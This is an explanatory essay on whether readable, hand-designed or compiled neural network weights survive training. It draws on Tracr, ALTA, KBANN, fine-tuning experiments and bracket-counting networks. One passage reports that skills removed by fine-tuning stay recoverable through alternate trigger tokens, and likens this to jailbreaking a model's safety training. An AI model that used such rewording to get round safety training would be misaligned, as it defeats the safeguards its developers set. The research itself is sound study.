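# Whether Readable Structure in Neural Network Weights Survives Training, and Whether It Can Be Made To

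## What it means to read a network's weights, and for a design to survive training

Parameter-level interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out what its weights are for. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a network multiplies and adds as it turns an input into an output, and a large network has billions of them. Ordinarily, an automatic procedure called training adjusts them until the network does its job, and afterwards no one can say why a particular weight has its value. A person can also write weights by hand, or have a program write them, so that every number has a known purpose. Such a network starts out readable, but that doesn't settle whether it stays readable after further training, or whether the trainer can do anything to keep it readable.

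The absolute value, |x|, which strips a number of its minus sign, makes an example small enough to follow by hand. A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and applies a fixed function, its activation function. A common choice is relu (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Two relu neurons are enough:

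|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The first neuron multiplies x by 1 and the second by −1, so the input weights are (1, −1). The network then adds the two results with output weights (1, 1). Anyone can see from these four numbers that one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones.

### What training does to a weight

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

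Suppose someone damages the |x| network by setting its second output weight to 0.5. On the input −2 it now returns 1 instead of 2, a squared error of 1. One gradient step of size 0.1 raises the output weight to 0.9 and moves the same neuron's input weight from −1 to −1.2, so the network returns 2.16. A person would have repaired only the output weight, but gradient descent changes both because the output depends only on their product, and changing either one reduces the error. With small enough steps, the two weights end up near −1.20 and 0.83, which give a perfect |x| but aren't values a person would have chosen.

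If training starts from the undamaged design, the loss is zero on every input, so plain gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. The design is at risk when the loss includes something it was not built to minimise. This happens in fine-tuning, which is further training of a network that already has useful weights, usually on new data or a new task. It also happens when the trainer adds a regulariser, a term in the loss that penalises some weights more than others. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights.

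### Reading weights and reading activations

Most interpretability research looks at activations, which are neurons' outputs for a particular input. Given 3, the two neurons of the |x| network have activations 3 and 0; given −3, they have 0 and 3. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The activations show only that the second neuron responded to the negative numbers tried so far, but its input weight of −1 shows that it responds to all negative numbers.

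This makes reading weights attractive, but it is hard to do in larger networks. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compared a network's weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program and named three obstacles to reading them. A weight between two hidden neurons means little until one knows what those neurons represent. Neurons often affect each other through intermediate layers, so no single weight captures the connection. There are also too many weights, including many small ones that may or may not matter. The first layer is the exception because its weights connect directly to pixels or other inputs that people already understand.

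Language models have recently begun to read weights too, and they run into the same limits. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify the game a small network played by looking at its raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test. Astra named the right game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. On three new games, it recovered where things sit on the board but mostly missed how the game works. They concluded that Astra mainly reads the input layer. In another experiment from *Sparks*, summarised in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Astra had to identify which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to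 hear). It failed from the weights alone but succeeded once it could inspect attention patterns, which are a kind of activation. Although the weights determine everything a network will do, activations are often easier to interpret for now.

### Where designed weights come from

Four weights are easy to write by hand, but writing the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is so laborious that researchers have built compilers to do it. A transformer handles a sequence of tokens (words or symbols). Its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and its MLP layers process each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream.

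*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match these parts. An elementwise operation does what an MLP layer could do at each position. A select operation chooses which positions each position attends to, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions, as attention does. For example, a three-line RASP program can compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks each token that is an x, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages the marks. For the sequence x, a, c, x, the program returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

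Tracr, a compiler built at Google DeepMind (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), turns such programs into working transformer weights. It traces the program to build a graph of operations and works out every value each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an attention or MLP block, using a library of hand-made blocks, and assigns the blocks to layers. Finally, it gives every variable its own reserved dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the matrices. The letter-counting program becomes a model with a residual stream 14 numbers wide. Twelve of these hold the input, one holds the mark for "this is an x", and one holds the answer.

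Lindner and colleagues sort Tracr's limits into expressivity, efficiency and realism. RASP programs produce definite outputs, whereas a language model produces probabilities, and RASP attention is all or nothing. A Tracr model reserves space for each variable in every layer, even if only one layer needs it, while trained models pack their information far more tightly. The compiler also gives each variable its own coordinate axis, which makes the model unusually easy to read, so a tool that works on a Tracr model has met only a minimum standard. Tracr also leaves out normalisation layers and assumes MLP biases and absolute positions, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that current components violate those assumptions. Compilers have begun to address this mismatch. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes several that write a processor or a file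 system into existing Qwen language models.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) is a second language and compiler, with support for loops and a smaller MLP. Tracr turns a function of several variables into a table of every possible combination, while ALTA stores only the rules that matter, using roughly one hidden unit per rule. In a program that checks whether a string has an odd number of ones, one rule might change the current position from even to odd if it is unfinished and its left neighbour is finished and odd. ALTA's program for SCAN, a test of following commands built from simpler ones, has more than 10^60 possible combinations of variables and compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

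ALTA keeps most of Tracr's limits, but Shaw and colleagues also proved a theorem relevant to survival. A set of rules is minimal for some training data if removing any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change an output on that data. If the rules are minimal, the compiled MLP weights are at a strict coordinate-wise optimum of a regularised loss, meaning that a slight change to any one weight increases the loss. If the rules are not minimal, the weights are not at such an optimum, and some can change freely without affecting any training prediction. The training data therefore do nothing to preserve parts of the design that they never exercise. The theorem only covers changes to one weight at a time, though, and gradient descent changes them all together.

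Another route, available since late 2026, is to have a language model write the weights directly. In the Takehi experiments, Astra wrote a network that plays the arcade game Breakout with only 815 of its 20,486 weights non-zero. A network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses nearly all of its weights. Goworek and colleagues then asked two language models to translate the written network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The method depends on having a program to write. On handwritten digit recognition, which has no short set of rules, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

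The readability of compiled weights does not carry over to trained ones. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP programs from Tracr weights, using about 533,000 program-weight pairs, and 73% of the programs it produced behaved identically to the originals. They warned that the decompiler would be difficult to use on real models because Tracr weights are sparse and orderly, while weights from gradient descent are dense and unstructured.

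### Different weights, same function

Part of that disorder has no bearing on what a network computes. Take the |x| network, double the first neuron's input weight and halve its output weight, then do the reverse to the second neuron. The input weights become (2, −0.5) and the output weights (0.5, 2). Since relu(2x) is exactly twice relu(x), the changes cancel:

0.5 · relu(2x) + 2 · relu(−0.5x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|

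This is rescaling symmetry. Permutation symmetry means that listing the two neurons in the opposite order, so that the input weights read (−1, 1), gives the same sum. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these and other changes that leave a network's function the same. Permutation works with any activation function, but rescaling needs one like relu, whose output scales by the same factor as its input (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026).

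An equal-loss set is all the weight settings that reach the same loss. For the |x| network, the perfect settings are the rescalings of the original and the rescalings of its swap. Bigger networks have far more. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, which is about 2.6 × 10^35 for the 32 units in the Breakout network's first layer. Attention heads have still more freedom because they compare positions through the product of two matrices. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the second leaves the head's behaviour the same. A compiled attention head could lose all its zeros this way without any change in what it computes. Relu networks can also have hidden symmetries beyond rescaling and permutation, for instance when a neuron never switches on and its weights can drift without effect.

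Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to whether anything has happened. The table compares each version of the |x| network with the original, as lists of four numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

| Version | Input weights | Output weights | Correct? | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
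| Original | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Rescaled | (2, −0.5) | (0.5, 2) | yes | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| Swapped | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes | 2.83 | 0 |
| Second neuron cut off | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0.87 |

The swap moves the weights by 2.83 without changing the network's output. Cutting off a neuron moves them by only 1 but makes the output wrong for every negative input, yet this broken network is the closest of the three to the original on both measures. A regulariser can remove some of the ambiguity. The weight decay penalty is 4 for the original and 8.5 for the rescaled version, so it favours the original over the rescaled version. The penalty for the swapped version is also 4, so weight decay does not favour either the original or the swapped version.

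### Three senses in which a design can survive

Designed weights can be fragile. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a single standard PPO update removed most of the success of a game-playing network with designed weights. Even when a network still works after training, "the design survived" can mean different things, and one can easily be true without another.

Numerical persistence means that the weights after training are close in value to those before. Distance and cosine similarity measure it, but they have the weakness just described. It helps to first put both networks into a standard form by scaling each neuron so that its input weight has size 1, then sorting the neurons. This makes the first three rows of the table identical.

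Pattern persistence means that the recognisable arrangement of zeros, repeated values and blocks is still there after training. One way to measure it is to compare sparsity masks, which record which weights are zero, from before and after training and count how many entries agree. Another is to check whether the weights still fall into a few clusters of repeated values. The original |x| network uses only 1 and −1, and rescaling breaks that pattern without changing the function the network computes. If training shifted each of the Breakout network's 19,671 zeros by 0.001, the total distance would be about 0.14, which is negligible beside single weights of up to 1,000, but a strict mask would no longer count any of them as zero. The result can therefore depend heavily on how small a weight the person measuring chooses to count as zero.

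Mechanism persistence means that the trained network still computes its answer by the designed procedure. Correct outputs do not establish this. Give the neurons biases, constants added before the relu, and another two-neuron network becomes possible:

2 · relu(x) − relu(x + 1) + 1

This equals |x| for every x from −1 to 1. If the training data stay in that range, any loss computed on them is the same for it as for the design, though it returns 1 instead of 3 at x = −3.

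Ablation, or removing part of a network to see what depends on it, exposes the difference. Removing the second neuron of the original makes the output wrong only for negative inputs, whereas removing the second neuron here makes it wrong for inputs of both signs. Researchers can also intervene more delicately, by running the network on one input while overwriting a neuron's activation with the value it has on another. Running the original on 3 with the second neuron held at its value for −5 gives 3 + 5 = 8. The rescaled network also gives 8, so the rescaling doesn't affect the result of this test, though it would have counted as a change when measured by distance.

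Probes provide weaker evidence. A probe is a small model trained to predict a designed variable, such as "this token is an x", from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Deciding how much must match for the mechanism to count as the same is partly a matter of judgement. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model by training a projection of its residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The compressed model was nearly perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8. They traced the gap to one variable, the position each token should move to. The compiled model had a separate dimension for every possible position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The compressed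 model still followed the program's steps, so the procedure survived unless the variables must also be stored the same way.

Researchers hold four main views about what to expect from a designed network and what to do about it. Some expect training to adjust and extend the design while leaving the original procedure recognisable, and they test this by fine-tuning compiled transformers. Others expect training to move away from any design that the loss does not reward, even when it starts from a golden network, a small and usually hand-built network that already solves its task perfectly. A third group would use penalties or constraints to keep the weights from departing from the design. A fourth would train networks to be readable from the start, for instance by forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero.

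## The view that training builds on a designed structure

The reason to expect a design to survive training is that gradient descent moves in small steps from the current weights. If a neuron already computes something useful for a new task, a small change to its outgoing weights reduces the loss immediately. Developing a replacement neuron would take many steps, and the first few might not reduce the loss at all. So training should reuse a designed part whenever it helps with the new task.

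The |x| network is a simple example. If we add a constant to its output, starting at 0, and train the network to return |x| + 1 on inputs of both signs and various sizes, every output is 1 too low at first. Gradient descent raises the constant and makes both slopes steeper, because both changes reduce the error. As the constant nears 1, the steeper slopes start to cause errors, and training flattens them again. With small enough steps, the four designed weights return to (1, −1) and (1, 1) and the constant settles at 1, so the network computes |x| exactly as before and then adds 1.

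This is an easy case because the new task contains the old one. Experiments on larger networks vary the size of the training steps and how much the design helps with the new task.

### Rules written into weights

In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin built a system around the same expectation. The system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), translates an expert's logical rules into weights and trains the network on examples. A second program then turns the trained weights back into rules. Towell and Shavlik wanted to correct rules that were roughly right, such as those biologists had published about DNA.

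Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the translation. Each statement in the rules gets its own neuron, whose output is near 1 when the statement is true and near 0 when it is false. Suppose A holds if B, C and D hold and E does not. KBANN sets the weights from B, C and D to 4 and the weight from E to −4, and gives A's neuron a threshold of 10. In general, a rule with P conditions that must be true gets a threshold of 4(P − ½). The neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs

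1 / (1 + e^(−(sum − threshold)))

When the inputs satisfy the rule, the sum is 12 and the output is 0.88. If D is false, or if E is true, the sum is 8 and the output is 0.12.

KBANN then adds inputs that the rules don't use and connects neighbouring layers with weights of zero, so that training can learn what the expert left out. Finally, it adds a small random number to every weight, so that neurons with identical weights don't stay identical throughout training. This last step rules out strict pattern persistence before training starts.

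One test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that mark where a gene begins. The 14 starting rules required particular letters about 10 and 35 positions before the gene, plus a "conformation" pattern meant to capture the twist of the DNA. The rules were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data.

Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) used a method called MofN to read the trained network. MofN groups a neuron's incoming weights by size, replaces each weight with its group's average and drops the groups that never affect the outcome. It then readjusts the thresholds and writes each neuron as a rule. An example in their *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* has three weights of about 6.1, four of about 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9. Any two large weights exceed the threshold, but one large weight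 and all four small ones add up to only about 10.5. MofN therefore drops the small weights and writes the neuron as the rule "at least two of these three conditions hold".

The extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the promoter training examples. They still centred on the two regions the experts had named and on many of the same letters, but training had loosened them to accept imperfect matches and had removed the conformation rules. EITHER, a program that edits rules directly without a neural network, also removed the conformation rules, which suggests that the data gave them little support.

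This only counts as survival if the neurons still mean what they meant before. MofN depends on this, because it labels each extracted rule with the name the neuron had at the start. The support for this assumption is thin, and the papers by Towell and Shavlik report no measurement of it. Towell and Shavlik first wrote that examining trained networks "validates" the assumption. By 1993 they had softened this to say that the meanings "usually are quite stable", and noted that an earlier researcher, Sutton, had doubted whether this was true in general.

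The accuracy of the extracted rules doesn't show whether the neurons are labelled correctly, because a rule set classifies DNA equally well whatever its intermediate conclusions are called. The overlap between the old and new letter patterns is better evidence, because MofN extracts those patterns from the trained weights. The rules were also a poor guide to the network's mistakes, giving the same wrong answer on only 10% of the promoter examples that the network misclassified.

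A second DNA network adds some indirect support. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added neurons with no assigned meaning to a network that finds splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out surplus DNA. After training, the designed neurons almost always stayed close to fully on or fully off. The added ones did so less reliably, and the researchers sometimes had to force them into on-off behaviour before MofN could read them. However, the researchers froze the designed neurons that stood for definitions, which helped keep those neurons close to on or off.

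Training can also fail to remove a bad design. Towell and Shavlik took an artificial problem whose correct rule was "exactly two of these six features are present." They damaged the rule in 15 ways and built each damaged version into a network. With seven of these versions, the network could not fit even its training examples, while an ordinary network with random starting weights learned the same problem reliably from 47% of the data. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that training would remove a bad design and the network would then learn like an ordinary one, but training got stuck in a local minimum, where any small change to the weights increases the loss.

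KBANN's stability may be partly due to the shape of its neurons' output function, which is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. A neuron on the flat part receives only small updates. Towell and Shavlik ran into this problem at the output layer, where networks whose initial outputs were wrong but close to 0 or 1 hardly changed under the usual squared-error loss. They switched to a different loss to fix it. Hidden neurons have the same flat regions, so some of the stability could come from slow training there, regardless of whether the design was useful.

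### A compiled transformer that learns a new count

Three decades later, compilers and interpretability tools allowed a more direct test. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used Tracr to compile a transformer that counts the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b.

They also planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. In some strings, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount. If that amount is 1, a string with nine a's always has ten b's, and the network can get the right answer by counting a's and adding 1. The shortcut fails on strings without this correlation. For a string with three a's and seven b's, it gives 4 instead of 7. Jain and colleagues varied the share of strings with the correlation from none to all. They also varied the learning rate, which sets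 the size of each training step, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

The added step is called a wrapper. If the original network computes f(x), the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where f is the old skill and g is a small change applied to its result. In the counting network, f counts the a's, and in the |x| + 1 network, f takes the absolute value. In both, g adds 1. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning usually leaves f unchanged and learns g.

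The table shows how often the fine-tuned network counted the b's correctly, in per cent.

| Learning rate | No correlation in training; tested without it | Correlation in every training string; tested with it | Correlation in every training string; tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 27.2 | 94.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 28.7 | 98.3 | 0.2 |

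When every training string had the correlation, the network learned the shortcut at all four rates. It did well on strings with the correlation and failed almost completely on strings without it. Its attention also stayed on the a's, which is easy to check in a Tracr model because compiled attention patterns are clean.

Without the correlation, counting a's did not help, and the outcome depended on the learning rate. The network learned to count b's at both 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, its attention spread to the b's but also remained on the a's, so the designed pattern survived beside a new one. At 0.1, training distorted the designed pattern. When Jain and colleagues retrained the networks on the old task with small steps, the old skill came back in the one fine-tuned at 0.01 but not in the one fine-tuned at 0.1.

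At the two smallest rates, attention stayed on the a's even without the correlation, but the network hadn't learned the new task. At 0.0001, it counted b's correctly 28.7% of the time, and it could no longer count a's reliably either, with only 10.6% accuracy on the same strings. The surviving attention pattern is weak support for the view that training builds on a designed structure, because training hadn't produced a network that could do either task.

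The shortcut was also easier to dislodge than the last column suggests. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network still learned to count b's properly when 80% of the training strings had the correlation, and scored 97% on strings without it. When 90% had it, the score fell to 39.3%. At a learning rate of 0.001, the network relied on the shortcut even when half of the strings contradicted it. So a wrapper forms when the old skill nearly solves the new task and the learning rate is too low, or the exceptions too rare, for the network to learn a better solution.

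Attention maps only show which parts of the input a network attends to, so Jain and colleagues removed weights to test whether the old counting procedure still worked. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the old task's loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the loss would fall if the weight were zero. They then deleted the weights with the highest estimates. In models that had trained on correlated strings, deleting a single weight improved accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%. The network still gave a range of counts after the deletion, so its accuracy didn't come from repeating one number.

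Deleting one weight brought back most of the skill, so the rest of the mechanism for that skill must still have been in place. This is the best evidence that a mechanism in a compiled model can survive training. The effect appeared only in models trained on correlated strings, where counting a's was still useful.

The experiment measured neither numerical nor pattern persistence. As with KBANN, the exact pattern was lost before training began. Tracr's weights are so sparse that they made training unstable, so Jain and colleagues added a little random noise to all of them. They also used plain gradient descent with momentum, because the adaptive optimisers that are standard for language models made the instability worse. These choices limited the disturbance to the design, and the results may not carry over to training that disturbs it more.

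A second compiled model is a clearer example of training reusing a designed structure. It finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, using alphabetical order. Its first block sorts the letters, and its third block reads off the one in fifth place. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find the letter at a different rank, a task that requires the same sorting step, so only the reading step has to change.

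At the smallest learning rate, 0.0001, the sorting pattern stayed, the reading pattern changed, and the network got 91.1% of the answers right on strings without a planted correlation. Larger learning rates damaged the sorting pattern. Accuracy was only 28.5% at 0.001 and 52.6% at 0.01, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the network did badly because it had lost its ability to sort. A rate of 0.1 also damaged the sorting pattern, but the network scored 99.3%. Presumably it had found another way to solve the task, without reusing the designed sorting.

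In the two models, the learning rate mattered at least as much as the usefulness of the design. A perfectly suited sorting step survived only the smallest of the four rates, while attention to the a's survived every rate when the correlation was always present. Jain and colleagues deliberately limit their claims to fine-tuning with small steps, typically between a tenth and a thousandth of the size used in the original training. Developers usually fine-tune this way, but the claim that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities" partly reflects how little such training moves the weights.

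### Skills that a network learned for itself

Jain and colleagues also tested models that had learned their first skill through training. These tests can show whether fine-tuning tends to preserve whatever is already in the weights, which is the more general claim behind this view, but not whether a design survives, because no one designed these weights.

The first set of models had about 3 million weights and trained on strings from an artificial grammar. Each string began with tokens that specified a task, such as "count" and "a". The models learned five kinds of counting and look-up task, and were then fine-tuned to count only b's. In some fine-tuning data, the number of b's was again tied to the number of a's, this time with one more b than a. The researchers also varied how often the models had counted b's in their original training. Models that had rarely done so could barely count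 b's when fine-tuning began, and counting a's was their best available substitute.

In one of these runs, counting b's made up 0.1% of the original tasks, and every fine-tuning string had the correlation. After 10,000 small steps, the model answered 99.9% of correlated strings correctly and none of the others. Its accuracy at counting a's had fallen from 100% to 2.3%, so it appeared from its outputs to have forgotten how.

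However, in models of this kind trained at the smaller learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons out of thousands restored the old skill and reduced accuracy on the new task. A linear probe could also predict the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. The probe did noticeably worse only when the learning rate was higher and the model had rarely counted b's in its original training. Because pruning is an intervention, it provides evidence about mechanism persistence, though the evidence is less precise than in the compiled model because nobody knew in advance how these models counted. The result shows that the skill was recoverable, but not that each step of the procedure was the same.

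The researchers then retrained the models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If the original model had plenty of practice with b's, it could count a's again within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had little practice, this took about 3,000 steps. A model that had only ever learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate to learn to count a's. This model is a useful baseline because any trained counter would probably learn a second letter faster than a new network would. The retrained models' advantage over it was large in the first case but modest in the second, where the old skill seemed to have disappeared most completely.

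Even training aimed at removing a skill left much of it in place. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned some models to return the number of b's when the input asked for the number of a's. Probes could still find the number of a's inside these models, and reverse fine-tuning brought the skill back about as quickly as before.

In another variant, the models had three tokens that all meant "count". One had appeared with every letter, while the other two had only appeared with a. Fine-tuning on b's used the first token. Afterwards, the models could no longer count a's when the input contained that token, but those that had practised enough on b's before fine-tuning still counted a's perfectly with either of the other two. Jain and colleagues compare this to jailbreaking, where a user rewords a request to get round a language model's safety training.

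The last test used something closer to a language model. Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million weights to write short children's stories from instructions, including an instruction to add a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. One method was to add the twist instruction to stories without twists, so that the model learned to ignore it. After that, a classifier found twists in 12% of the model's stories, the same rate as for a control model that had never been trained on a story with a twist.

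Both models then trained on stories with twists. The fine-tuned model reached 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300, compared with 31% and 44% for the control model. By 3,000 steps the control model had caught up, with 81% to the fine-tuned model's 75%. The fine-tuned model's early lead suggests that it had retained some information about twists, and probes of its activations supported this. But the lead is little evidence of which weights held that information or whether they had changed.

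Jain and colleagues point to contemporary work by Kotha and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues that supports the same conclusion in other settings. Still, a model with 91 million weights is tiny by current standards. A fast recovery could also mean either that the old mechanism is intact behind a wrapper or that the weights stayed close enough to the old solution for further training to return them to it quickly. Pruning can distinguish between these explanations because it restores the skill without further training, but the story models had no pruning test.

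### Hand-built starts and transplants

Three smaller experiments test whether a network benefits from starting with a useful part already built in. Some give more evidence than others about whether that part survives training.

In the first, an independent researcher set the weights of part of a network by hand, drawing on mechanisms found in trained networks and on human reasoning about the task. The researcher then fine-tuned the network on a small version of IsarStep, a dataset of formal mathematical proofs in which a model has to supply a missing step. The hand-built start improved accuracy over random starting weights by 6.1 percentage points when only the model's first guess counted, and by 9.1 points when any of its first ten guesses could be right. It used only 18% of the modules of a conventionally pretrained model and achieved most of that model's accuracy.

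These results are preliminary, and they measure how useful the design was as a starting point. A network could learn faster from the design and then overwrite it completely. The accuracy figures would be the same as if the design had survived, so they don't establish persistence in any of the three senses.

The second experiment looked for what was left of an earlier representation. It used Domineering, a game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. A small network learned to play on a 16 × 16 board and, as an extra task, to work out how many more vertical than horizontal moves were available in each of 16 sectors of the board. The experimenter copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one. All the new neurons and attention heads in those layers started with output weights of zero, so at first the copied part worked just as it had before.

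The larger network then trained on the game alone. After this training, a linear probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in the sector counts, compared with about 28% in a large network that started from random weights. Each figure is an average over three training runs. A copied network that had never learned the extra task did worse than the random start, so the small advantage seems to come from what the copied network had learned rather than from the copying itself.

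The gap shrank as training went on. One extrapolation of the curve levelled off above zero, and another fell to zero. Even if the gap lasts, a probe result is only weak evidence that the mechanism persists. The small network had been trained specifically to produce the sector counts, but after further training the probe could not recover two-thirds of the variation in them. Most of the readable representation had gone, even though the copied part helped the larger network learn the game faster.

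In the third experiment, the transplanted part computed a specific function. In *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023) wanted to give a network an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions over others. They began with a transformer that had learned to compute the remainder when a + ab is divided by 7. They then searched for a subnetwork that could compute ab by itself, by training a mask that sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They copied this subnetwork into a new transformer, filled in the remaining weights at random, and trained the new transformer to compute a² + ab.

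The training data was deliberately ambiguous. In 1,000 of the examples, a and b were equal, so a² + ab gave the same answer as 2b² or a² + b². Only additional examples in which a and b differed could distinguish the correct formula from the others. With 1,000 of these, the networks with the transplant were almost perfect, while networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6%. The transplant made up only about 3% to 7% of the weights, and it worked at least as well as copying the whole original network.

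A random selection of the same number of weights from the original network also helped, but it needed about six times as much data to reach perfect accuracy. This control matters because the two tasks are similar, so almost any weights from the first might have helped somewhat with the second. Zhang and colleagues also used the method on image classifiers, where a transplant made the networks rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture.

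This is strong evidence that training will build around a useful mechanism when one is present. It can't show that training would leave the mechanism alone, because Zhang and colleagues froze the transplanted weights. Freezing guaranteed complete numerical and pattern persistence, and it preserved the mechanism inside the transplant. The rest of the network could have learned not to use the transplant's output, but the gain in accuracy suggests that it did use it.

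## The view that training abandons a design its loss does not reward

Training can damage a design even when the design already solves the task perfectly, because a perfect solution doesn't always have the lowest loss.

Weight decay moves the |x| network away from its design. Suppose we train it on the inputs 1 and −1, and add 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. The design makes no errors, but its penalty is 0.4. If all four weights shrink to about 0.894, the network returns 0.8 instead of 1, which adds an error of 0.04 but reduces the penalty to 0.32. The total is then 0.36, the minimum for this loss. Training that starts from the correct network therefore ends with a network that is wrong on every input except 0.

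Many networks can represent an exact rule, such as "as many b's as a's", but training only produces approximations that fail on long strings. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argued that the training objective is the cause, so more data or more training steps wouldn't help. The usual explanation is a poor search or too little data. To test their claim, they built a golden network, which follows the rule exactly, by hand and compared its loss with that of worse networks.

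### Counting with one neuron

The clearest version of the argument uses a single relu neuron that counts brackets. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, studied a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and feeds the neuron's last output back into it:

after an opening bracket: new output = max(0, U × old output + a)

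after a closing bracket: new output = max(0, U × old output + b)

The output should be 0 exactly when every opening bracket has a partner. El-Naggar and colleagues proved that this holds for strings of every length if and only if a is positive, b equals −a, and U equals 1. If U is below 1, the existing count shrinks at each step and can never exceed a/(1 − U), so a long enough run of closing brackets brings it to 0 too early. If U is above 1, the existing count grows at each step. With U = 1.001, a = 1 and b = −1, ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones leave a remainder of 0.1, and a hundred of each leave 11.

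The training strings had at most 50 symbols, and their maximum depth averaged only 8.5 open brackets. At that depth, a U of 1.001 gives almost the same answer as a U of 1, so training on these strings did little to push U to exactly 1.

El-Naggar and colleagues then mapped the loss around the design, changing U in steps of 0.0001 and a in steps of 0.004. The network counted correctly for longest at the design, but two common loss functions were both lowest elsewhere. One reason is that the network's final output passes through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that KBANN's neurons use, which never reaches 0 or 1. On a balanced string, the design returns 0.38 where the target is 0. This classifies the string correctly but leaves the loss above zero, and small changes to the counting weights can reduce it.

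The map keeps the output weights fixed, though. Multiplying the output weights and biases by a large number would bring the loss close to zero while leaving the counting exact. So the loss doesn't rule out exact counting, but doesn't favor it over a slightly faulty counter that gets all the training strings right.

The researchers also started training from the exact weights. In ten runs with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises the network for giving the right answer a low probability, accuracy on the training strings stayed at 100%. It averaged 95.5% on strings of 52 to 100 symbols but only 2.9% on strings of 1,000, where the first mistake came at about symbol 844 on average. Since the first mistake came so late, the neuron was presumably still counting, with weights that were slightly off. The designed mechanism probably survived approximately, but the network could no longer count correctly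 on strings of every length.

The size of the training steps may partly explain why U moved away from 1. The researchers used Adam, an optimiser whose first steps are about as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient is. The learning rate was 0.01, while the loss map covered changes in U no larger than 0.0005. Steps this large could move U away from 1 even if the loss were lowest there.

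El-Naggar (2024) tested the role of the loss more directly in *What Really Counts*, using a larger hand-built bracket network with four hidden layers. After training on strings of length 8 with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy loss, the network scored 48% on strings of length 50, about chance. El-Naggar then replaced the sigmoid with an output clipped to between 0 and 1, and cross-entropy with squared error. With these changes, the design's loss was exactly zero, so training did not change the weights and the network kept its 100% accuracy.

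In a separate set of runs, El-Naggar added a penalty to this clipped version. An L1 penalty grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty, like weight decay, grows with the sum of their squares. With either penalty, accuracy on long strings fell to 50%. This is good evidence for the view, because the design stayed in place when its loss was zero and broke down when a penalty meant that changing the weights could lower the loss. But clipped networks trained from random starting weights averaged only 54.3% on strings of 50 symbols, so a loss that preserves a finished design may be of little use for finding one.

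### The golden network for a's and b's

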